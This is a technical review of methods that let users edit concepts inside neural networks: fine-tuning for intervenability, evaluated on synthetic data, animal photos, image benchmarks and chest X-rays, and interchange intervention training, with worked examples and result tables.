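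Now suppose fine-tuning raises the first weight to 1.5 and leaves the other weight and the bias unchanged. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The unedited probability becomes 0.45 and the edited one 0.68, so the same edit now changes the prediction to "abnormal". In the synthetic-data experiments, g is also a single logistic layer, but it takes 256 activations as input instead of two.

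Patient B has a normal X-ray and no fluid, but his z = (0.9, 0.3), so the probe wrongly predicts fluid. When the doctor sets fluid to 0, the formula gives z′ = (0.18, 0.3). The table compares both patients before and after the change in g's first weight.

| Patient | First weight | P(abnormal), unedited | P(abnormal), edited | Plain loss | Edited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (abnormal) | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
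| A (abnormal) | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| B (normal) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| B (normal) | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

With the new, larger weight, the network predicts both patients correctly after the doctor's corrections but both incorrectly without them. With the old weight, it predicted B correctly either way. The average edited loss falls from 0.60 to 0.36, while the average plain loss rises from 0.62 to 0.78. At β = 1, the objective includes only the edited loss, so the new weight scores better. For these two patients, the old weight would score better only if β were below about 0.4.

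The example is deliberately unfavorable, since the probe gets the fluid wrong for both patients. When the probe is right about a patient's fluid, the larger weight would usually improve the unedited prediction too. The net effect on accuracy without edits depends on how often the representation encodes the concept incorrectly and how well the concept predicts the target.

### When only some concepts are corrected

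A doctor may correct one or two findings and leave the rest unchecked, which can make the prediction worse even when correcting every error would help. Suppose a network grades a knee by counting its abnormal findings. The knee has a bone spur but no swelling, while the probe reports swelling but no spur. The count is 1, which is correct because the two errors cancel out. If the doctor adds the spur without removing the swelling, the count becomes 2.

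*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines *intervention harm* as the expected loss after correcting a given set of concepts minus the expected loss before. This is the negative of intervenability for a strategy that always corrects the same set. The paper studies bottleneck models with an extra path that bypasses the concepts. Training these models on the loss after correcting every concept reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones.

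Laguna and colleagues correct a random half of the concepts at a time, which covers many more combinations but still constrains only the average loss. There are 1,716 ways to pick six of the thirteen X-ray concepts, and fine-tuning pairs each image with at most 150 of them. The average loss can be low even if a few corrections consistently make predictions worse.

The strategy used in training should therefore resemble what users will do. Editing a random half of the concepts may be closer to this than it seems, because the probe already reads many concepts correctly, and editing a random six may change only one or two readings by much. Laguna and colleagues kept the same strategy throughout fine-tuning and suggest that learning a strategy along with the weights could improve the results.

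### What the objective leaves unspecified

All the edits in training are corrections, and the loss compares each resulting prediction with the input's true label. The objective therefore never specifies what the network should predict after a counterfactual edit.

Adding counterfactual values to π would not solve the problem. Suppose the program sets fluid to 1 for a healthy patient. The formula still compares the prediction with y, which is "normal", so training would penalise the network for responding to the edit. With enough such examples, g would learn to ignore the concept.

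Training on corrections alone can also leave the response to counterfactual edits undetermined. Suppose z contains two copies of "fluid", both always accurate, and the probe reads only the first. One version of g bases its diagnosis on the first copy, and another uses the second. Corrections change nothing because both copies are already right, so the two versions have the same loss at every value of β. But if a doctor sets "fluid" to present for a clear lung, the edit changes only the first copy. The first version then switches to "abnormal", while the second still predicts "normal".

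A fine-tuned network may well respond to counterfactual edits, since g receives only z′, which doesn't indicate whether the requested values are true. If a patient without fluid also had the representation (0.2, 1), setting fluid to 1 would raise the probability of "abnormal" to 0.68, just as it did for patient A. Whether that is right depends on how fluid relates to the diagnosis when everything else about the patient stays the same. Training g to get such cases right requires correct answers from a separate source. Interchange intervention training gets them from a causal model.

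## How much does fine-tuning for intervenability help, and what does it cost?

Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned networks for intervenability on seven datasets, and concept edits became more effective on all of them. On most datasets, the network also predicted about as well as before, or better, without edits. The clear exception was a set of bird photographs, where unedited predictions got visibly worse. The experiments did not include a network that received the same extra training in the same layers without any concepts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in accuracy without edits comes from the concepts.

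### How the experiments work

The probe and the fine-tuning use only the small validation set, and all the results come from a separate test set. Laguna and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds. Each run also used a newly simulated dataset in the synthetic experiments and a new split of the data in the animal photograph experiments.

They compared the tuned network with five others:

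- The untouched black box, which they edited through a probe.
- A CBM trained from scratch to predict the concepts and the target together. It had concept labels for the whole training set, so on the X-rays it saw about eight times as many as the tuned network.
- A post hoc CBM built on the probe's concept predictions. This was their own version of the method, with an architecture as close as possible to that of the other networks.
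- A black box with *multitask fine-tuning*, which continues training all the layers to predict the target and, through the probe, the concepts. Edits work in the same three steps as before.
- A black box with *appended concepts*, whose later layers receive the concept values as extra inputs alongside z. During training, a program replaces each value with 0.5 half of the time, so that the network learns to cope with missing values. On an unedited test image, every concept is set to 0.5.

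The last three also trained on the validation set, so the comparison with them is fairer than the one with the untouched black box. Laguna and colleagues plot the results after edits as curves, without a table of values, so readers can see which network gained more from corrections but not exactly how much more.

### Synthetic data with complete and incomplete concepts

The synthetic data let the researchers control whether the listed concepts contain everything relevant to the target. Each of the 50,000 rows has 1,500 input numbers. A randomly initialised network turns these into 30 yes/no concepts, and a second random network computes a yes/no target from the concepts alone, which is the structure a CBM assumes.

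Corrections improved the untouched black box in this setting, but much less than they improved the CBM. After fine-tuning for intervenability, the black box's intervention curve was comparable to the CBM's. The post hoc CBM did slightly worse. Multitask fine-tuning and appending concepts did worse still, and corrections helped the networks they produced less than they helped the untouched black box.

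In the second setting, the first random network produces 120 attributes and the target depends on all of them, but only 30 have labels. A CBM has to predict the target from those 30 concepts alone, while a black box can use any information in the input. The black boxes now outperformed the CBM. Fine-tuning made corrections more effective, and the fine-tuned black boxes still outperformed the CBM.

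Corrections made the post hoc CBM's predictions worse here. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the cause may be *leakage*, where a concept score contains information about the target beyond the concept itself. For example, if the score for a listed concept A also tends to rise when an unlisted attribute B is present, the new head can use A's score as evidence of B. Replacing the score with the true value of A removes that evidence, so the prediction may get worse even though A is now right.

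The tuned black box has less of this problem because g still receives all of z, including any information about B in directions that the edit doesn't change. The tuned g was also trained on thousands of corrected representations, whereas the head of a post hoc CBM is trained only on the probe's own predictions.

Adding a second path from z to the output slightly raised the post hoc CBM's average performance but didn't make its intervention curve any steeper.

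*SL-CBM* (2026), from another group, introduces a bottleneck model that ties concepts to image regions. The paper tested interventions on bird photographs by replacing up to 110 predicted concepts with their true values. Only the new model benefited, and a post hoc CBM got worse. The harm to post hoc CBMs therefore doesn't seem limited to Laguna and colleagues' version or to their simulated data.

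### How few labelled examples are enough

In the simpler synthetic setting, Laguna and colleagues also reduced the validation set from 10,000 examples to 5,000, 1,000, 500, 100 and 50 (0.5% of the original). Corrections to the tuned network became somewhat less effective as the set shrank, but they still had a substantial effect at 50 examples. The tuned network beat the baselines at every size. Corrections to the post hoc CBM lost much more of their effect, and a CBM trained on the same small sets also did worse.

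With 50 examples, each pass through the data is a single batch, so 150 passes amount to only 150 updates of g.

This result may not carry over to X-rays. The synthetic data generator sets its thresholds so that every concept is present in half the rows, so even the smallest set has about 25 positive examples of each concept for fitting the probe. Half a percent of the larger X-ray collection's validation set is only 27 images, and a rare finding such as a fracture might not appear in any of them. Without any positive examples, it would be impossible to fit a fracture probe and make edits through it.

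### Animals and birds

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species, with 85 attributes such as "fierce". The original network already had an AUROC of 0.996, which left little room for improvement. Corrections still helped, and helped more after fine-tuning. The tuned network even surpassed the CBM, while multitask fine-tuning and appended concepts again did worse. The pattern held when Laguna and colleagues replaced the early layers with Inception, another standard image network.

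The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 attributes. In both datasets, all photographs of a species share the same attribute values, so knowing the true values partly reveals the species.

The CBM did very well on the bird dataset. Corrections also improved the original black box, and fine-tuning made them considerably more effective. But without corrections, the fine-tuned network and the post hoc CBM were both visibly worse than the original black box. Laguna and colleagues attribute this to a poor association between the concepts and the representations the black box had learned.

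That explanation fits the earlier example of patient B, where g came to rely too heavily on a poorly encoded concept.

A simpler possible explanation is that the validation set has too few images. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, and only some of them are in the validation set, so retraining the last layers of a 200-way classifier on that set could reduce its accuracy with or without concepts. The post hoc CBM's drop in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because its head was also trained on the validation set and depends on how well the probe predicts the concepts.

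Retraining g on the same photographs without edits would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the small dataset. Fine-tuning with β below 1, which keeps the loss on unedited images in the objective, would show how much of the drop is avoidable. Laguna and colleagues ran neither experiment, so the bird results show that fine-tuning at β = 1 can reduce performance, but not that making edits effective has to reduce it.

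### Concept labels from other AI models

Laguna and colleagues used everyday images to test whether the method works without human annotators. They generated the concepts with the language model GPT-3 and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to determine which concepts each image has. For each concept, CLIP compared the image with a description of the concept and a description of its absence. They used 143 concepts for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they sorted 4,751 candidates into 25 groups of similar concepts and picked four from each group, favoring those most strongly associated with the class.

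The early layers came from Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, and were followed by four fully connected layers. Training a CBM of this kind from scratch would have taken too much compute, so these experiments don't include one. Fine-tuning for intervenability beat the other methods on both datasets.

These experiments show that the procedure scales to large networks and that approximate labels are good enough to train on. They provide less evidence about what a human user would gain. A "correction" here replaces the probe's output with CLIP's label, and CLIP is a strong image classifier. Its labels for 143 concepts in a photograph would probably be enough to identify the class without the original network. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a better model, and a person who disagreed with CLIP about whether a concept applies might see a smaller benefit.

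### Chest X-rays

The X-ray experiments most resemble the doctor's situation, because the concept labels differ from image to image and come from radiologists' reports. After removing uncertain labels and keeping one image per patient, Laguna and colleagues had 54,276 X-rays from a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and 49,408 from Stanford (CheXpert).

In both collections, corrections did not improve the original networks' predictions. After fine-tuning, corrections helped, and the networks' unedited predictions also improved. The fine-tuned networks predicted better than the CBMs both before and after corrections. For the post hoc CBMs, corrections had little effect or made predictions worse, with or without the second path from z to the output.

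The CBM's loss in this comparison is surprising, since it had concept labels for the whole training set and edits always reach its final layers. The training method does not seem to be the reason, because training the CBM's two halves together, one after the other, or independently (with the second half learning from true concept values) gave similar results on MIMIC-CXR. Part of the difference is that the CBM started lower, with an AUROC of 0.765 before any corrections, compared with 0.808 for the tuned network.

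The X-ray test is easier than it might seem because the networks predict whether an X-ray shows any finding, and twelve of the thirteen concepts are themselves findings (the other is the presence of support devices, such as tubes). Once a doctor marks a fracture as present, the right answer is "finding", whatever else the image shows. The tuned g could get most of the benefit by learning that a strong reading on any of these twelve concepts means an abnormal image.

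Corrections might help less where the link between findings and diagnosis is more complicated, which is the case that motivated editing concepts. But the easy target makes the failure of the networks that weren't fine-tuned more striking, because the edits practically supplied the answer and the later layers still didn't use it.

### What happens to unedited predictions

The table shows each network's AUROC for the target without any edits, averaged over the ten runs. The synthetic results are for the complete set of concepts. The table omits the bird and ImageNet results because Laguna and colleagues report them only as curves.

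| Data | Untouched black box | Tuned for intervenability | Post hoc CBM | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| AwA2 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.873 | 0.888 | – |
| CheXpert | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.786 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.765 |

The gains on the X-rays are much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.007 on MIMIC-CXR and about 0.01 on CheXpert. AUPR also rose by 0.027 on both. The fall of 0.006 on CIFAR-10 is small but probably real, since the standard deviations there were only 0.001 and 0.003. On the synthetic data they were about 0.05, so an average gain of 0.009 could easily be chance. (Much of that variation comes from simulating a new dataset for each run. Comparing the two networks within each run would be more informative, but the paper doesn't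 report this.)

Fine-tuning thus did little or no harm on four of these five datasets and minor harm on CIFAR-10. The probe predicts the concepts as well as before because fine-tuning does not change h.

Without edits, the post hoc CBM predicted at least as well as the tuned network on every dataset except MIMIC-CXR, so the reason to fine-tune is to improve how the network responds to edits. Someone who only wanted better unedited predictions could use the post hoc CBM and avoid searching for z′ during training.

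### Better probabilities, but from a poor start

Laguna and colleagues also report that fine-tuning often improves *calibration*, which is how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated network gives X-rays a 70% chance of a finding, about 70% of them have one. The tuned network was better calibrated than the untouched network and the CBM on all three yes/no tasks (the synthetic data and the two X-ray collections). The researchers attribute this to a regularising effect that makes the network less overconfident.

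The Brier scores for the target show the same improvement. Lower is better.

| Data | Untouched black box | Tuned for intervenability | Post hoc CBM | Multitask | Appended concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.460 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.471 | 0.470 |
| AwA2 | 0.199 | 0.195 | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.902 | 0.624 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| CheXpert | 0.305 | 0.201 | 0.207 | 0.297 | 0.329 |
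| MIMIC-CXR | 0.444 | 0.314 | 0.301 | 0.450 | 0.459 |

Even after fine-tuning, the network's Brier scores are about the same as or worse than those of a trivial forecast. On a yes/no task, always answering "50%" gives a Brier score of 0.25. The tuned network does worse than that on both MIMIC-CXR and the synthetic data, although it ranks cases much better than chance. On CIFAR-10, giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would score 0.90, about the same as the tuned network. Fine-tuning removed a large part of a severe calibration problem on the yes/no tasks, but a doctor still shouldn't take the tuned network's probabilities at face value.

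Fine-tuning for intervenability brought almost no improvement when the original network was less badly calibrated, as on the animal dataset, and the other three methods that used the validation set all did better.

### Would the same layers improve without concepts?

The tuned network differs from the untouched one in two ways, either of which could improve its unedited predictions. Its later layers learned from corrected representations, and they also trained on several thousand labelled images that were not used to train the untouched network. MIMIC-CXR had about 5,400 of these extra images, on top of some 43,400 training images.

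The second could do so even with few extra images. The black box trained for 300 epochs on its X-ray training set, so h may have separated those images much more cleanly than it separates new ones, and g may have learned to give extreme probabilities that new images don't justify. Retraining g on images that h has not learned from would give it representations closer to those of new images, which should make its probabilities more moderate without requiring any concept labels.

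None of the five baselines freezes h and retrains the same layers on the same validation images for the same number of passes, using the ordinary loss on the unedited representations. This comparison, which corresponds to β = 0 in the combined objective, would settle the matter and is easy to run.

The post hoc CBM provides the best indirect evidence that the gains don't require concept edits. It never trained on an edited representation, but like the tuned network, it has a frozen h and later layers trained on the validation images. It had a higher AUROC than the untouched black box on both X-ray collections, and its Brier scores improved by about as much as the tuned network's. It achieved this even though its head receives only the probe's concept predictions, thirteen numbers on the X-rays, which cannot contain more information about the image than z does.

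The post hoc CBM also depends on the concept labels, though, because the probe that produces its inputs was trained on them. Reducing z to thirteen medically relevant numbers could itself prevent overfitting. So the post hoc CBM is evidence that training doesn't need to include edits, but it doesn't show that concepts are irrelevant.

The other two baselines give some evidence that new images alone don't explain the improvement. Both trained on the same validation images, and neither improved on the untouched network's AUROC on the X-rays. But each has another feature that could explain its result. With appended concepts, the later layers learn with about half the true concept values available and then have to predict without any, so poor unedited performance is unsurprising. Multitask fine-tuning also updates h, which lets the whole network fit the validation images closely and become overconfident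 again.

On this evidence, some of the improvement in unedited predictions probably comes from retraining on new images, but it's unclear how much. To help explain the rest, Laguna and colleagues could run another control in which they shuffle the concept labels between images before making the edits. The edits would then disturb z without adding information about the image. If calibration still improved, the explanation would be that noisy inputs prevent overconfidence.

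The missing control matters less for the main claim, that fine-tuning makes edits more effective. Three of the baselines had the same validation images and concept labels, and corrections generally helped them less. Ordinary retraining also doesn't directly train g to respond to the probe's directions, though it could do so indirectly if the concepts are more reliable on new images than whatever g relied on before. The control would therefore be worth running for edits too, but ordinary retraining is unlikely to explain the change from no response to a strong one on the X-rays.

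### Sensitivity to the editing procedure

Corrections were more effective with a larger λ or a nonlinear probe than with the settings used in the main experiments, on both the synthetic data and the animal photographs. With tuned settings, corrections to a network that hasn't been fine-tuned would probably work better than the published curves show.

All of these tests used networks that had not been fine-tuned for intervenability, so they don't show how a tuned network behaves when the user's edits differ from those in training, for example because a hospital's software uses a larger λ. Fine-tuning teaches g to respond to edits of a particular size along one probe's directions, so g could respond differently to other edits.

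Cosine distance made edits less effective in networks that had not been fine-tuned. But when Laguna and colleagues also used it during fine-tuning, the tuned networks benefited from corrections as much as they had with Euclidean distance. This is good evidence that g can adapt to different kinds of edits, as long as the edits during training are of the same kind as those made later.

### Later work

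No independent group appears to have published a replication of fine-tuning for intervenability. All the evidence that it works comes from the original paper, although the code is public and most of the datasets are standard.

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* confirmed most of the original claims about post hoc CBMs, one of the baselines, but could not fully reproduce the claim that they preserve the original network's performance. This makes it more notable that Laguna and colleagues' version outperformed the untouched network on the X-rays, and it is another reason to suspect that the extra images helped.

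Some of the same researchers have since improved edits in networks that already have a bottleneck. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds a small module to a trained CBM that predicts how the concepts vary together, so correcting one can also update the estimates of related ones. Corrections then helped much more than in a standard CBM, without retraining the rest of the network. The method does not apply directly to a black box, but it highlights a limitation of the simulated edits used there, in which the search tries to keep every unedited concept at the probe's original value. If a doctor marks pneumonia as present, the search still tries to keep the old value for lung opacity, even if the two usually occur together.

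*Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) presents the most similar later method, which is used to debug medical classifiers. The method builds a CBM on top of a frozen image network and looks for cases the CBM gets wrong. For each one, a program ranks the concepts by how strongly they affect the correct answer, then tries setting the top few to 0 or 1 until the prediction becomes correct. The edited concept values and the correct answer then become a new training example for the final layer, the only part that changes.

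On 1,000 X-rays from CheXpert with five possible findings, the average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.84 and accuracy from 57% to 59%. AUROC for consolidation rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but for edema it fell from 0.83 to 0.80. On ovarian ultrasound images, accuracy stayed at 85% on the main test set and rose from 74.0% to 75.3% on a second set that differed from the training data. AUROC hardly changed on either set.

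These figures are all for unedited predictions, so they don't show whether the retrained layer responds better to a doctor's corrections. The edits also differ from Laguna and colleagues' because the program keeps whichever values produce the correct diagnosis, even if they aren't true of the patient. The final layer might therefore learn to associate a correct diagnosis with findings that are not in the image. Thapa and colleagues don't compare their method with retraining the final layer on the same cases without edits, so their improvement of two percentage points, like the gains on MIMIC-CXR, might come from retraining alone.

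## How does interchange intervention training work, and what has it achieved?

Fine-tuning for intervenability compares every edited prediction with the input's own label, so the network has no correct answer to learn when a doctor edits its representation of a clear lung to add fluid. *Interchange intervention training* (IIT) takes the correct answers for its edits from a causal model, as distributed alignment search does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on three small networks: an image classifier, a network that follows navigation commands, and BERT.

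### Swapping part of a representation

To use IIT, a researcher first writes a causal model of the task. For chest X-rays, the model could have a yes/no variable for each finding and a rule that an image is abnormal if it shows any of them. The researcher then chooses an *alignment*, which assigns each variable to a part of the network. For example, "fluid" could be assigned to the first 20 entries of the representation z. Those entries don't need to encode fluid beforehand, because training is supposed to put the information there.

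Each training step uses a *base* input and a *source* input. Suppose the base image shows a clear lung and the source image shows fluid. In the causal model, the program replaces the base's value for fluid with the source's and recomputes the output, which changes from "normal" to "abnormal". It then runs the network on both images up to the cut, replaces the first 20 entries of the base's z with the source's, and runs the remaining layers. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. The loss compares the network's prediction after the swap with the causal model's output.

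Training on swaps also discourages the network from storing other information in the fluid entries. If the source has a fracture but no fluid, the causal model still gives "normal" after the swap. If the network stores some information about the fracture in those 20 entries and uses it, its prediction will shift towards "abnormal", which raises the loss.

### The loss and its two gradients

Let C(b, s, V) be the causal model's output for base b when variable V takes its value from source s. Let N(b, s, Π(V)) be the network's output when Π(V), the part assigned to V, takes its activations from s. The IIT loss is

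sum over pairs (b, s) of loss( C(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)) ).

The experiments use cross-entropy as the loss inside the sum. If a causal model has several intermediate variables, each has its own sum, and the program swaps one variable at a time. In their experiment with BERT, Geiger and colleagues added the IIT loss to the ordinary prediction loss with equal weight, so the objective still contains a term for unedited inputs. Fine-tuning for intervenability drops that term at β = 1.

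After a swap, part of the edited representation comes from the source and the rest from the base. Call these parts z_A and z_B. When backpropagation reaches the place of the swap, the gradient splits:

gradient for the early layers = gradient through z_A, computed on the source + gradient through z_B, computed on the base.

The early layers process both images with the same weights, so they get a gradient through each image, while the layers after the swap run once and get only one. In the X-ray example, training on a wrong answer changes how the early layers encode fluid in the source image and everything else in the base image.

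This matters when a network has several copies of a concept. If z contains a second copy of "fluid" outside the first 20 entries, the swap leaves that copy at the base's value. A network that relies on that copy will keep predicting "normal" when the causal model gives "abnormal". IIT penalises that error, which training on corrections alone can miss.

### The AND network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "P and Q". The causal model has one variable for P and one for Q, and its output is true if both are true. The network has two hidden units:

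h₁ = 0.45P + 0.05Q
h₂ = 0.05P + 0.5Q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

P and Q are 1 when true and 0 when false. The network predicts "true" if the output is above zero. The alignment assigns P to h₁ and Q to h₂.

| P | Q | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false |

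The network answers all four inputs correctly. Suppose we copy P from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). In the causal model, P and Q are then both true, so the output is true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.50, so the output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, and the prediction is "false".

The small cross-connections of 0.05 explain the failure. When both inputs are true, each hidden unit gets an extra 0.05 from the other input, and the total of 1.05 just passes the threshold. Without any of that extra 0.10, the network would fall short of the threshold. After the swap, h₁ comes from an input where Q is false and h₂ from an input where P is false, so both extras are missing. No real input produces this pair of hidden values, so ordinary training would never have exposed the problem.

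One IIT update on this swap corrects the network's prediction. A logistic function turns the output of −0.05 into a probability of 0.4875 for "true", so the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the output is 0.4875 − 1 = −0.5125. The paper's new parameters match a step with a learning rate of 0.1, which moves each parameter by 0.05125 times its effect on the output. The bias rises to −0.9488, the weight from P to h₁ to 0.5012, and the weight from Q to h₂ to 0.5512. The output weights rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The cross-connections don't change, because Q was 0 in the input that produced h₁ and P was 0 in the one that produced h₂.

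The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 = 0.13, so the prediction is "true". This swap combines the smallest h₁ that occurs when P is true with the smallest h₂ that occurs when Q is true, so every other swap that should give "true" has an output at least as high. The highest output among swaps that should give "false" is −0.28. Every swap therefore gives the correct prediction after the update, and the network still answers the four ordinary inputs correctly.

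### Interchange accuracy

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two models agree. The AND network is small enough that this can be computed exactly. Its four possible inputs form 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and each pair allows a swap of P or of Q, for a total of 32 swaps. The original network fails 6 of them, so its interchange accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. After the update, it is 100%. Real tasks have far too many pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate interchange accuracy from a random sample.

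The original network's 81.25% is only slightly better than the 75% a network would score by ignoring every swap, since only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the base's answer. It gets right the four that should turn "true" into "false", but it never turns "false" into "true". It also gets two of the other 24 wrong. An interchange accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested swaps should change the answer. When training BERT, Geiger and colleagues drew 20 sources for each base sentence pair and tried to make sure that ten of them would change the label.

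A single figure also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeds. These groups show where the causal model describes the network well and where it needs revising.

A network can reach perfect interchange accuracy even if some parts also carry information about variables assigned to other parts. In the repaired AND network, h₁ is 0.5012 when only P is true and 0.5512 when Q is true as well, so a probe could still read Q from h₁, but the difference is too small to change any answer. *InterpBench* (2024) uses a stricter form of IIT that also tests whether swapping unassigned parts leaves the output unchanged.

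### What zero loss guarantees

A causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network, under a given alignment, if every swap has the same effect in both. For all bases and sources,

C(b, s, V) = κ( N(b, s, Π(V)) ),

where κ converts the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the most probable class.

Zero IIT loss implies causal abstraction. The loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero. If the loss function is zero only when the network's answer matches the target, the network and the causal model agree on every swap, which is the definition of causal abstraction. The converse does not hold. The repaired AND network agrees with its causal model on all 32 swaps, but its loss is above zero because it isn't fully confident.

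In practice, training never quite meets the condition, because cross-entropy stays above zero for any finite output and training uses only a sample of the possible pairs. Researchers end up with an interchange accuracy on held-out pairs. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that a high score is evidence that the two models match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

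The guarantee also covers fewer kinds of edit than a user of a concept probe might want. The 2022 loss swaps one variable at a time, but a doctor may correct several findings at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines swaps that set several variables from different sources, and a researcher could train on those too.

A more serious gap is that a swap gives the fluid entries only values that some real image produces. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) describe interchange interventions as weaker than interventions that set a variable directly, and they treat abstractions based on the two as separate notions. Searching for a z′ that satisfies a probe is closer to setting the variable directly, and may find a pattern that no image produces. Even a network with perfect interchange accuracy could respond wrongly to such a pattern.

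### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST pointer-value retrieval. Each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A 0, 1, 2 or 3 points to the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 to the bottom left, and a 7, 8 or 9 to the bottom right. The causal model has one variable for each of the four digits, plus the pointing rule.

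The training set leaves out every grid with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test measures whether the network can handle these missing combinations. A network can get every training grid right and still learn that the answer is never 2 when the pointer selects the top right.

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, and assigned each digit to one quarter of an early layer. They compared IIT with two other ways of using the causal model. Multitask training attaches a linear probe to each quarter and trains the probe and the network together to predict the digit assigned there. Data augmentation pastes a random quarter of one input grid into another and labels the new image with the causal model's answer.

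| Training | Test accuracy | Test interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multitask | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multitask | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| IIT, same-position swaps only | 0.09% | 16.88% |

Training a probe jointly with the network did not change either test score on its own, but it helped when combined with IIT. This may be because the probes make each digit easier to find, while IIT's swaps make later layers use it.

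The last row shows that IIT succeeded here because of swaps between positions. All four variables have digits as values, so Geiger and colleagues could also copy, for example, the activations for a top-left 2 into the top-right quarter. When they allowed only swaps between matching positions, test accuracy fell from 93.93% to 0.09%. This is probably because no training grid has a 2 at the top right, so only a swap from another position can put one there. The causal model then provides the right answer for the swapped input.

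Data augmentation, which creates the same missing combinations in the input images, raised test accuracy to 90.90% without any swaps inside the network. Most of IIT's improvement over standard training may therefore come from new combinations with correct labels. IIT scored three percentage points higher than augmentation, but the paper doesn't report how much these figures varied between runs.

Interchange accuracy on training grids was a poor predictor of the result on test grids. With swaps only between matching positions, accuracy on training grids was 99.47%. Even the standard network scored 88.80% on training grids, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to convolutions keeping information from each region of the image in roughly the same place.

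### Navigation commands

In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network receives a grid of coloured shapes and a command such as "walk to the small red circle", and outputs a sequence of actions. The causal model reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target in the grid, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and produces the actions.

The network combines an image encoder with two recurrent networks, one that reads the command and one that generates the actions. Geiger and colleagues split the 75 activations at the command's noun into three groups of 25, one each for size, colour and shape. They split the 100 activations that start the action sequence into two groups of 50, one for each distance.

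Each test uses one kind of example that was left out of training: commands about yellow squares, commands about small cylinders, targets to the south-west, or sequences of more than ten actions. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then interchange accuracy, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | New colour pairing | New size pairing | New direction | Longer sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
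| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multitask | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multitask | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

IIT alone clearly beat multitask training only on new size pairings. On new colours and longer sequences, their ordinary accuracy was similar, given that runs varied by five or six points. Combining the two methods gave the highest average on every test, but the combined method still failed most of the time on new directions and longer sequences. In these tests, the causal model could compute the right actions for every input, so the remaining failures occur because the network can't apply the rules to unfamiliar cases.

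The ReaSCAN results don't include a comparison with data augmentation, which came close to IIT on the digits, so it's unclear how much of the gain on ReaSCAN depends on swapping activations.

### Sentence pairs

In the third task, MQNLI, a network predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences come from templates, so a program can compute every label. The causal model has a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The model then uses this relation to compute the relation between the full sentences.

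In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had fine-tuned BERT on this task to about 90% accuracy and found that the model partly represented such relations. With IIT, both accuracy and interchange accuracy came close to 100% when Geiger and colleagues assigned the variable to layer 6 or later, at the first sentence's verb. Assigning it to the first few layers gave lower accuracy.

Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but the resulting network had very low interchange accuracy, so a user who tried to change its verb-phrase relation would mostly get the wrong result. This is the paper's best evidence that correct predictions, even on a deliberately difficult test, do not show that a network computes its answer in a particular way.

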